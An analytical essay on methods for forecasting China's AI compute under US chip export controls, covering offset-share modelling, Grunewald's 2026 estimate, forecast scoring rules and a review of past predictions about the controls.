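Wargames are longer role-plays, usually with officials or specialists as players and umpires who decide what happens after each move. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2022), CNAS reported on a game about competition over semiconductors, centred on Taiwan's chip industry. *Intelligence Rising* puts players in charge of governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described patterns from 43 sessions of the game. Players often raced one another to build stronger AI, and the international agreements they reached were hard to make robust.

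The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. A team playing the opposing side can supply some of them. A team playing Beijing, for example, has to respond to an offer of chips, and it will soon notice that it can refuse the offer, ration the chips or attach conditions. A planner in Washington who treats the export licence as the last step might miss all three options.

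Counting outcomes across games does not give probabilities, however. The designers choose the starting crisis, often because it is dramatic, and the umpires decide whether a smuggling ring or a new chip factory succeeds, so the results depend partly on their assumptions. If no team in 43 games does a certain thing, the estimated upper limit on the chance of it in the next game is about 7 percent, but this applies only if the rules are the same and the players are similar. Organisers could learn more by running one game many times and changing a single feature, such as whether Washington can withdraw a licence. They rarely do, because specialists' time is expensive.

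### Expert panels and conditional trees

Panels of forecasters can give probabilities, but they need good questions. *Conditional Trees* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one way to find them. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about which events in the coming years would most change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. The institute counted a question as more informative the more forecasters expected its answer to change their minds. By this measure, the average question that would resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, though forecasters could be wrong about how much an answer should change their minds.

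The same approach works for shorter forecasts. Suppose that in December 2025 a panel gives a 28 percent chance that more than 200,000 H200s will reach mainland China by the end of 2026. It then considers two events that could happen by May:

| Event | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing approves large imports | 30% | 70% | 10% | 25 points |
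| Washington licenses over 500,000 chips | 60% | 30% | 25% | 2.4 points |

The average change is the sum of the possible revisions, each weighted by its probability. For the first event, it is 0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 18 ≈ 25 points. With these numbers, news about Beijing's approvals changes the forecast ten times as much on average as news about American licences, even though licences are easier to count.

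### Why conditional markets don't measure effects

A prediction market can also give conditional forecasts. For example, traders can buy a contract that pays if the United States bans a certain chip and China's lag exceeds nine months. If there is no ban, the market cancels all trades and returns the money. The price should then approximate the probability of a lag of more than nine months given a ban.

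Subtracting the price of the matching contract for no ban doesn't isolate the ban's effect, because a ban is also evidence that Chinese developers were doing well. Subtracting any two conditional forecasts has the same flaw. A market won't correct it, because traders profit by predicting what will happen if their contract's condition is met, whatever the cause. More traders and better information make the price a more accurate conditional probability, but they don't separate the ban's effect from the conditions that led to it.

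A prediction market on China's imports of H200 chips, conditional on a US offer to sell them, would have had a similar problem. The US opened sales after a summit with President Xi, and such offers are more likely when relations are good. If China is also more willing to buy at such times, the market would overstate the effect of an offer on imports when relations are poor.

Random decisions would solve the problem. If Washington settled 5 percent of its decisions at random and the market cancelled all trades on the other 95 percent, the two prices would differ only because of the policy. But a trader who put up $100,000 would expect only $5,000 of it to count, so few would research carefully, and governments are unlikely to choose chip policy at random. Some events are already close to random, such as which judges hear a legal challenge to the rule on rented compute. A panel can also give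 separate forecasts for fast and slow Chinese progress, which takes four questions instead of two. This removes the bias only if the panel has thought of everything that affects both Washington's decision and the outcome.

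## Combining the estimates in one model

Forecasts for separate channels need to be combined, because a buyer who loses one source of compute turns to the others. A small model can do this if it includes how much compute a restriction removes, how much each response channel could supply, how soon and at what cost, and a rule for what buyers do when a channel closes. That rule is easy to get wrong. In one well-known forecast for 2026, it made predicted smuggling fall just when buyers would have wanted more of it.

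### A three-year example

Suppose a country's developers would have had 300, 400 and 500 units of compute in use in the next three years, and a rule reduces each figure by 100. The table gives invented figures for the most compute each channel could add and its cost relative to the ordinary price. Delays appear as low capacity in the early years.

| Channel | Cost | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
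| Renting abroad | 1.1 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Smuggling | 1.75 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Domestic chips | 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Sum | | 40 | 70 | 110 |

The costs are roughly realistic. Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Nvidia's B30A would have given 2.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Huawei's 910C.

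Some uses of compute are not worth three times the ordinary price, so the offset share in year 3 is lower than the 110 percent that the capacities add up to. If 85 of the 100 lost units are worth that much, buyers take the 50 rented units, the 20 smuggled ones and 15 domestic ones, and the offset share is 85 percent. In the first two years, cost does not affect the total because buyers want everything on offer.

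The same rule applies if the restricting state bans renting. In year 3 the ban removes 50 units, but domestic factories have enough spare capacity to make 25 more. Buyers turn to those, so the amount recovered falls from 85 to 60. A forecaster who treated the channels separately would subtract the full 50 and get 35. In year 2 no channel has spare capacity, so the ban reduces the amount recovered by the full 40.

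Now suppose that renting is safe in year 1 and that the state then has a 55 percent chance each year of banning it. Renting is still possible with a probability of 45 percent in year 2 and 20 percent in year 3:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units recovered with renting | 40 | 70 | 85 |
| Units recovered without renting | | 30 | 60 |
| Expected offset share | 40% | 48% | 65% |
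| Expected total compute | 240 | 348 | 465 |

A simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times with different capacities, costs and dates. It may need steps shorter than a year when a channel is growing fast. Epoch AI divided its estimate of smuggling in 2024 among the quarters in proportion to Nvidia's H100 output one quarter earlier, which put 18 percent of the year's smuggled chips in the first quarter and 33 percent in the last.

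### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year, leaving out rented servers. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. These are the medians for the parts:

| Channel | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 230,000 |
| Domestic chips | 40,000 |
| Smuggling | 20,000 |
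| Proxy fabrication | 2,000 |
| Sum | 292,000 |

The import figure is the ceiling set by the US rule of January 2026, which limited exports of each chip to half the total its maker had ever sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) puts the ceiling at 890,000 H200-equivalents. That is 234,000 B300-equivalents, using the ratio of about 3.8 H200s to a B300 in IFP's production figures. Because the limit applies to cumulative sales, China could not count on importing that many every year.

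Grunewald put a 70 percent chance on imports reaching the ceiling, 20 percent on their falling somewhere across the range below it, and 10 percent on their being close to zero. There were already reasons to give the low outcomes more weight. CNAS noted in January that Chinese customs officials had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. Few H200s were ultimately imported.

The ceiling could also change. CNAS expected it to stay roughly the same because American buyers had switched to newer chips, but *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecast that it would rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter. Two quarters at that rate would add 79,000 B300-equivalents, more than Grunewald's other three channels combined.

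### Why the medians don't add up

The four medians sum to 292,000, while the median of the total is 320,000. That gap doesn't mean Grunewald made an arithmetic mistake. Suppose domestic chips will come to 20,000, 40,000 or 120,000 and smuggled chips to 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000, with each value equally likely and the two independent. The medians are 40,000 and 20,000. The nine possible totals, in thousands, are

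30, 40, 50, 60, **80**, 100, 130, 140, 180.

The median total is 80,000, a third more than the 60,000 from adding the channels' medians. Each channel is much further above its median in a good year than below it in a bad one, and a good year in just one channel is enough to raise the total. Means, unlike medians, can be added, so the channel means of 60,000 and 30,000 give a mean total of 90,000.

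Imports are skewed the other way, because their median is also about the most they could be. If the 20 percent is spread evenly between zero and the ceiling, the mean is

0.7 × 230,000 + 0.2 × 115,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 184,000.

This probably also explains why Grunewald expected legal imports to make up about 60 percent of the total and Huawei's domestic chips about 25 percent, while the medians imply 79 and 14 percent. His percentages seem to come from means, since the mean for legal imports, 184,000, is 58 percent of the 320,000 total.

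The low end of his interval is harder to explain. A 90% interval starting at 150,000 leaves a 5% chance of a lower total. But if imports have a 10% chance of being close to zero, the other channels would have to supply 150,000 or more in at least half of those cases, and their medians add up to only 62,000. Taken literally, the import weights imply a low end probably under 100,000. It takes a minute to check an interval against its worst scenario, and this is worth doing before publishing any forecast of this kind.

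### Smuggling when imports stop

Grunewald modelled smuggling as a share of the compute that China acquires in other ways. He acknowledged that this is a flaw, because if Beijing or Washington blocks imports, the modelled smuggling falls along with the other compute, even though buyers who can't get legal chips have more reason to look for smuggled ones.

At his median estimates, smuggling is 20,000 and the rest is 272,000, so smuggling equals 7.4 percent of the rest. If imports fall to zero, the rest is 42,000, and 7.4 percent of that is about 3,000. Domestic production could be much higher than its median, which raises the smuggling estimate to perhaps 4,000.

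As an illustration, suppose instead that smugglers keep up their 20,000 and also replace 10 to 30 percent of the 230,000 lost imports, which is another 23,000 to 69,000:

| Assumption | Smuggled | Total | Offset share from smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports at the ceiling | 20,000 | 292,000 | |
| No imports, Grunewald's rule | 4,000 | 46,000 | −7% |
| No imports, smugglers replace 10% | 43,000 | 85,000 | 10% |
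| No imports, smugglers replace 30% | 89,000 | 131,000 | 30% |

The total in the last row is nearly three times the total under Grunewald's rule, though the two rows differ only in how smuggling responds. These totals leave out renting, which was probably the easiest way to replace an H200 in early 2026.

The range of 10 to 30 percent is a guess, but one episode gives it some support. During the H20 restriction of 2025, smugglers brought in an estimated 44,000 H100-equivalents in about three months, though not all of this smuggling was a response to the restriction. The H200 allowance, spread over a year, is about 218,000 a quarter, so smuggling at the same rate would have replaced at most 20 percent of it. However, buyers facing a gap five times as large would presumably have tried harder to fill it.

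Smugglers could probably have moved that many chips. Epoch AI later estimated that 480,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally in 2025. That is about 126,000 B300-equivalents, more than the highest figure in the table. Grunewald's starting point of 20,000 therefore looks like a bigger problem than his rule. It is below even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the year before, about 50,000.

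### Other rules for smuggling

IFP's model assumes that smuggled chips are a fixed share of US companies' output. IFP starts with the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, which it calculates was 4 percent of US output that year. It then applies the same percentage to the 6.89 million B300-equivalents it expected US companies to produce in 2026. The result is 276,000, almost 14 times Grunewald's figure.

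A steady percentage has some support. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 is about 3.5 percent of the 13.9 million H100-equivalents that IFP attributes to US companies that year. But the rule doesn't adjust smuggling for shortages. IFP includes smuggling only in scenarios where the United States bans exports, and it assumes the same 4 percent no matter how many legal chips the ban removes.

In IFP's nine scenarios, too, the result depends heavily on this one input. With a ban and no smuggling, the United States acquires 31 times as much compute as China. With smuggling, it acquires 11.7 times as much, or 11.2 times if the chips that go to China come out of other customers' supply. This displacement matters much more when legal sales are large. If China buys 45 percent of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the American advantage is 2.4 times if Nvidia can make extra chips for China and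 1.7 times if it can't.

Epoch AI did build in a response to shortage. For the months of the H20 restriction, it raised the upper end of the range for one seller's annual volume from 12,000 chips to 40,000. It could do so because journalists had already reported a seller operating on that scale. Someone forecasting the next restriction has no such report and needs a general rule. A workable one is

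smuggled chips = smaller of (baseline + r × lost legal supply) and (chips that smugglers can divert),

where r is the share of the lost supply that buyers try to replace this way. The second limit depends on how many advanced chips there are in countries with weak controls, and on enforcement. Without it, a large enough restriction would produce more smuggling than there are chips to smuggle.

### Closing the gaps

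The restricting state reacts too. Four gaps in the US controls have closed since 2022:

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 chips | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 |
| H20 chip | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 |
| Overseas data centres | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 |

The gaps were open for 60 months in all, so they closed at a rate of 4 in 5 years, or 0.8 a year. If the chance of closing is the same at every moment, the probability that a gap closes within a year is

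1 − e^(−0.8) ≈ 55 percent,

the figure in the three-year example.

Several of the dates are debatable. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries had applied without a gap since November 2023. But after the government said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, many companies acted as if the requirement had lapsed. An industry source quoted in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* thought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad during that period. This apparent gap belongs in the table because a model of adaptation should follow what companies did.

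For overseas data centres, the 18 months run from the same announcement in May 2025 to the rule that National Law Review describes. But Chinese companies could rent chips abroad long before that announcement. Counting from the first chip controls in October 2022 gives 49 months.

The table also leaves out gaps that are still open, which makes the government look quicker to close gaps than it is. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the November rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent servers in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. That gap had been open for 49 months. Including it lowers the rate to 4 closures in 9.1 years and the annual probability to 36 percent. If the overseas gap also dates from 2022, the probability is 29 percent. A range of 30 to 55 percent seems reasonable.

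A constant chance also describes governments poorly, because officials have to notice a gap, agree that it matters and write a rule. It implies that about half of these gaps should have closed within their first year, and none did. Suppose instead that the chance of a ban on renting is only 10 percent by the start of year 2 in the example, but 70 percent by the start of year 3. The expected offset share then rises from 48 to 66 percent in year 2, but only from 65 to 68 percent in year 3. The timing therefore matters much more for a forecast of the next year or two than for later years.

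Closing a gap usually stops new supply without removing what has already arrived. Chinese companies kept the H800s they had bought, and according to The Next Web, the May 2026 guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they were already running. The November rule, however, can end existing rentals. A model needs to record, for each channel, whether closing it affects only new supply or existing supply as well.

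A closed gap can also reopen, as the one for the H20 chip did on the American side within three months. Or it can stay open in practice because nobody enforces the rule. ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had pushed for. If a forecaster thinks there is a 55 percent chance of a rule within a year and a 60 percent chance that officials would enforce it, the chance of an effective ban is 33 percent.

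The November rule shows how large this term can be. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of press coverage, reports that before the rule, IFP forecast that China's compute from all channels would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million of that total. If the rule only stopped rentals from growing, the 2027 total would be 7 million, a fifth lower. If other channels then replaced a quarter of the 1.8 million lost, it would be about 7.5 million. A forecast that assumed the mid-2026 rules were permanent would have missed most of this reduction within months.

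### Errors that move together

How far the errors in a total cancel depends on how closely they are correlated. For n parts of equal size, each with standard deviation s, and a correlation of ρ between any two, the total has a standard deviation of

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With three parts, that is 1.7s if the errors are independent and 3s if they always move together.

Epoch AI divided 2025 into the periods before, during and after the H20 restriction. Drawing smuggling volumes independently for each period would have made the estimate for 2025 look more certain than the one for 2024, only because 2025 was split into three. Epoch AI therefore applied a shared random factor to all three periods and adjusted the factor's size until the two years had the same relative spread.

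The range of estimates for China's total compute depends on whether errors are treated as correlated or independent. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents assumes that its four sources all err in the same direction. Treating their errors as independent narrows the range to roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

Errors in the channel estimates can be positively or negatively correlated. A mistake about how much Chinese developers want compute would make the estimates for every channel too high or too low together, and a crackdown on front companies in Malaysia would reduce both smuggling and renting. But when legal imports turn out lower than expected, smuggling and domestic sales should turn out higher, because buyers substitute one source for another. It's better to model these causes directly, by drawing demand and enforcement once in each run and letting the channels respond, than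 to guess a correlation for every pair of channels.

### Counting the same chip twice

The same smuggled chips can be counted twice, once when they leave a legal supply chain and again when a dealer sells them in China. Five cases appear in Epoch AI's records of both stages. A larger possible overlap involves the Financial Times report on smuggling during the H20 restriction. Many of the servers in that report came from Supermicro, so some may belong to the scheme that prosecutors later alleged. Adding the newspaper's 44,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's 282,000 of alleged diversion could therefore overstate the total for known cases by up to 16 percent.

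A combined model can count the same chip in more than one channel. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia may own chips that its parent uses over the network, so one forecaster might count them as purchases and another as rented compute. A server smuggled into China and then leased to a developer could appear as both smuggled and rented. Huawei chips with dies from TSMC could appear under both domestic production and proxy fabrication. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to give each chip two labels, one for how it was acquired and one for where it runs, and to use only one of the two when calculating the total.

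Comparing a total with one from another source can reveal larger mistakes. IFP's estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China in 2026 includes 1 million rented, so China would own 3.6 million. Epoch AI calculates that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 plus IFP's forecast of US output in 2026 come to 46 million, and a tenth of that is 4.6 million. IFP's figure for owned compute is about a fifth below this rough estimate, which is close for this subject.

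Shares of the total are a worse check than amounts. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that rented compute was more than a third of China's supply, and in November that it was about a fifth. But its estimate of the amount seems to have risen slightly, from 1 million H100-equivalents to about 1.2 million. The newer figure covers only rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, which is probably most of them. The share fell because ChinaTalk greatly raised its estimate of China's other compute.

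### Testing the inputs

To find out which inputs matter, a forecaster can change one at a time and leave the others alone. The table does this for the sum of Grunewald's medians, 292,000, using values from other sources where they exist:

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0 | 62,000 | 309,000 | 371,000 |
| Smuggling | 4,000 | 276,000 | 276,000 | 548,000 |
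| Domestic chips | 35,000 | 287,000 | 232,000 | 484,000 |
| Proxy fabrication | 0 | 290,000 | 20,000 | 310,000 |

The high value for imports assumes that the ceiling rises for two quarters as IAPS expected. For domestic chips, the low value assumes that Huawei has enough memory for only 175,000 910Cs, and the high value is Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. Even a tenfold error in the estimate for proxy fabrication would barely change the result, so it isn't worth another week of research.

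Changing one input at a time ignores how a change in one channel affects the others. It sets imports to zero, for example, but leaves smuggling at 20,000. The most informative tests change a policy and let the other channels adjust.

The effect of changing an input can also depend on the input's starting value. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate divides 558,000 chips by the share of China's fleet that is working at any moment, and ChinaTalk warns that each percentage point in that share changes the result by about 186,000. That figure is the average between 10 and 30 percent. Near the central value of 20 percent, one point changes the result by about 140,000, but going from 10 to 11 percent changes it by about 500,000. An input in the denominator should therefore be tested from several starting values, especially low ones.

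Later estimates also allow a rough reworking of the whole forecast. Perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 H200s had reached mainland China by the autumn of 2026, or about 12,000 B300-equivalents. With Epoch AI's figure for Huawei and smuggling at its 2025 level, the total is

12,000 + 232,000 + 126,000 = 370,000.

The new total is only 16 percent above Grunewald's forecast of 320,000 and well inside his interval, although his import figure was too high by more than 200,000 and the other two figures were far too low. The new total is uncertain because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is partly a forecast, half of those chips use slower memory, and arrests may have reduced smuggling since 2025. Still, the forecast could easily prove close on the total despite being wrong about the parts. It would then be useful for estimating how much compute China would have, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether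 to license H200s or tighten controls on memory.

### When a simple range is better

Each extra input brings its own uncertainty. Suppose a model multiplies four independent inputs, such as the number of dealers, the chips each one sells, the share that reaches China and the computing power per chip. If the forecaster knows each to within a factor of two either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of

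2^√4 = 4 either way.

Anyone who can estimate the result directly to within a factor of three does better without the model. To match that accuracy with the model, they would need to know each input to within a factor of about 1.7.

Rented compute before the November rule was a case of this kind. King's upper bound for it was 13 times the lower bound. ChinaTalk's simulation was more detailed, but detail about known deals couldn't reduce the uncertainty in its allowance for undiscovered deals.

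In such cases a forecaster can reduce the initial loss by a range of offset shares taken from comparable restrictions. If China loses its 230,000 B300-equivalents of imports and the range for the first year is 10 to 50 percent, the net loss is 115,000 to 207,000. The high end is less than twice the low end, which is a narrower range than most published estimates of smuggling alone. But this range is only as reliable as the range of offset shares, and some comparison cases, such as German gas, would fall outside the 10 to 50 percent assumed here.

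A range is also enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. But it does not help a government choose which channel to close next, because that choice depends on where the displaced buyers would go. In the three-year example, a government that knew only that the offset share was 85 percent in year 3 could not tell that banning 50 units of rented compute would remove only 25.

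## Scoring forecasts and revising them

Suppose two forecasters both think that the November 2026 rule on rented compute will leave China with 1 million fewer H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The first expects China to have 7.5 million with the rule and 8.5 million without it, while the second expects 6.5 million and 7.5 million. If China has 7.4 million, the first predicted the total far better, but nobody can observe whether the rule reduced the total by 1 million.

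Forecasters can score predictions about things that leave a record, such as shipments, Huawei's output, seizures and the lag of Chinese models. They can only argue about what would have happened without the restrictions, and that argument is more productive if they wrote down their expectations in advance.

### Yes-or-no questions

Will Beijing keep tight limits on H200 imports through next summer? The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

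score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score.)

A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance that Beijing will keep tight limits scores 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it doesn't. With a forecast of 95 percent, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.90. A forecaster who believes 75 percent can expect a score of 0.19 by reporting that figure and a worse score, 0.23, by reporting 95 percent. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that a score is "proper" when it gives forecasters no incentive to report anything but their true beliefs.

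A forecaster may get a low score, which indicates accuracy, only because the questions were easy. GJ Open, a forecasting website, therefore ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

### Scoring a range

The interval score works for forecasts that give a range. For an interval from l to u,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the outcome),

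where α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower is again better, so a narrow interval does well when it is right. A 95% interval has an α of 0.05, so each unit of distance costs 40 points.

Grunewald and Aird gave a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000 for the number of chips smuggled into China in 2025. With Epoch AI's central estimate of 280,000 as the outcome, the score is

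199,850 + 40 × 80,000 ≈ 3.4 million.

This number means little without another forecast to compare it with. The ordinary scale also barely rewards precision at the low end, because raising the lower limit from 150 to 15,000 would hardly change the score. Taking logarithms of the limits and the outcome fixes this by measuring relative errors. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* found that using the log scale noticeably changed the ranking of COVID-19 models.

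The table compares the 2023 forecast with a hypothetical one with a 95% interval of 1,000 to 150,000. The outcomes are Epoch AI's central estimate and the two ends of its 90% interval.

| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 2023 forecast, ordinary scale | 2023 forecast, log scale | Rival, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 0.2 million | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 280,000 | 3.4 million | 20.7 | 30.0 |
| 751,000 | 22.2 million | 60.1 | 69.4 |

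The rival forecast scores better if the true number is below about 158,000, which has roughly a one in six chance on Epoch AI's figures. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) warns that errors in the outcome data can put forecasts in the wrong order. One remedy is to average each forecast's score over the plausible outcomes. If Epoch AI's range is roughly lognormal, the 2023 forecast averages about 25 and the rival about 32, so the 2023 forecast has the better average despite the penalty for the width of its interval.

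The outcome is also not fully independent of the forecaster, because Epoch AI's model borrows from Grunewald's later work and he gave feedback on the report. But the result made his earlier forecast look worse, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

Grunewald and Aird's forecast of a 20 percent chance of more than 25,000 chips is easier to score. Epoch AI's whole range lies above 25,000, so the Brier score is 0.8² = 0.64 whatever the exact number. That is a poor score, but events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so a single question can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident.

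### Arguing about the counterfactual

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding effort on questions that nobody can ever resolve by scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. For example, two separate panels might each estimate how much compute China would have had without the November rule, and each member would earn more for being closer to the other panel's median. If the members cannot communicate, they can usually best predict the other panel's answer by using the evidence that both panels have.

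Karger and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. People scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the results as promising but suggests testing whether they hold outside that experiment's setup. In a second study the outcome was unobservable, so the study could show how the method works but not how accurate it is. Two panels can also agree because they share a mistake. In mid-2025, for example, both might have relied on the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips, which was about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate.

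### Those who expected a squeeze

Most public forecasts about the US controls gave no numbers to score. In October 2022, Gregory Allen made the best-known case for a severe squeeze in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, describing the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". That phrase describes what Washington wanted, so it would remain true even if the controls failed.

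Allen also expected "a devastating blow for the makers of advanced chips in China", and thought the most advanced factories of SMIC and the memory maker YMTC might have to slow or halt production without American spare parts and technicians. But SMIC kept its factory running and was making 7-nanometre phone processors by 2023. In an interview with The Wire China late that year, Allen conceded that this "really challenged the assumption" about spare parts. He added that his title had been about the future of AI, "not 'crushing China immediately in AI.'" That is a fair reading of the title, but no amount of Chinese progress can disprove a claim about the future that has no date.

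Some of Allen's narrower predictions were accurate. He warned that Chinese companies could buy more chips than their data centres abroad needed and smuggle the rest home, which resembles later suspicions about Megaspeed. He also expected the US to blacklist the chip designer Cambricon soon, and it did in December 2022. But he expected China to be left with only chips for individual computers, such as games consoles, whereas Nvidia was soon selling it the A800 for data centres. In the 2023 interview he saw few Republican leaders who wanted looser controls, but two years later a Republican president allowed sales of the H200 to China.

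On 27 October 2022, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the rules were "largely depriving the country of the computing power it needs" to train AI at scale. Over the next year, Chinese customers bought A800s and H800s with the computing power of about 155,000 H100s. On paper, that was enough for five simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The claim was therefore wrong for its first year, unless "at scale" meant training runs far larger than any developer was then doing.

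Other warnings could not be proven wrong. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* said that losing American chips "could put China's entire future as an AI superpower in jeopardy". If China thrives, that would not disprove the warning, because the danger may have been real but avoided.

Some of these authors had interests in the outcome. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for Allen's 2022 analysis. Schmidt invests in AI companies, and Allen had worked on AI at the US Defense Department.

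### Those who expected the controls to backfire

Critics made the opposite case fairly precisely in September 2022, after news of the first restrictions on Nvidia. As Allen summarised it, Chinese data-centre companies would suffer at first, but the sales Nvidia lost would go to Chinese chipmakers, who would use the money to become competitive. Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of China's AI chip sales at the time. By 2025 its share was below 60 percent, partly because Beijing discouraged purchases.

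The critics were right about the customers, but competitive output has not followed so far. Allen had replied that controls on chipmaking machines would prevent it. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

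Later versions of the argument were vaguer about timing. In May 2025 the think tank ITIF called the loss of the Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease" that would "ultimately" harm the United States. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, also from 2025, called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and said that Chinese research "could well produce breakthrough technologies". Neither gave a date by which the harm or the breakthroughs should appear. The CSIS article recommends more public money for the semiconductor industry, and one of its authors is a trade lawyer who specialises in that industry.

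A claim can also be so weak that it is unlikely to be proved wrong. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the controls alone "will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI". Any better Chinese model would confirm this, even if the controls had delayed that model by two years.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, but nobody can score that remark as a forecast. Huang had a commercial interest in selling chips to China. Chris McGuire, who disputed the remark, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which introduced the controls. Their interests don't settle which of them is right.

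### Later assessments

Chris Miller judged several outcomes separately in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He found that restrictions on tools had significantly slowed Chinese chipmaking and had left China with almost no AI infrastructure to offer abroad. He found only one deal to export it, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. But he concluded that the controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality".

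Miller stated explicitly that without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 and would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Other researchers can dispute how quickly SMIC would have learned to use the machines. Miller used the Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's output, but his conclusion that China was a marginal producer would hold even if output were four times as high.

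He gave no similar counterfactual for models. He found Chinese and American models fairly evenly matched, so the controls did not keep Chinese developers from being competitive. The controls may still have slowed them, because with more chips they might have been level or ahead.

By December 2025 Allen's view had become more mixed. In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) said the controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies. He thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips without the controls, though nobody can test that claim.

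Allen's comparison with other industries is better evidence. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars without American export controls, so growth in a controlled industry doesn't prove that controls caused it. He also uses a 2024 analysis by Bernstein, a research firm, to argue that the complexity of each part of the chip industry predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does. This evidence is harder to interpret because the United States tends to control the most complex parts most strictly.

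Overall, forecasters who expected a squeeze have been more accurate about hardware but too pessimistic about Chinese models. Those who expected the restrictions to backfire were right that Chinese companies would try harder to replace American suppliers, but these efforts have not yet made up for the missing machines and memory.

People disagree about more than the controls' effects. Brookings describes an argument by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that the case for strict controls depends on whether superintelligence is near. Two people could therefore agree on every number for China's compute and still disagree about whether the controls were worthwhile.

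### Indicators

A forecaster doesn't have to wait for the final outcome to revise a forecast. These indicators report at very different speeds:

| Indicator | Approximate delay | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-market prices | Days to weeks | Higher demand also raises prices |
| Leases abroad | Days to months | The press mostly hears about large deals |
| Customs records | Weeks, but analysis may take months | False labels and transit countries |
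| Memory output | A quarter or more | Chips using the memory appear months later |
| US licence data | Six months or more for the H200 | Approved chips may never arrive |
| Criminal charges | Almost a year in the Supermicro case | They depend on enforcement |

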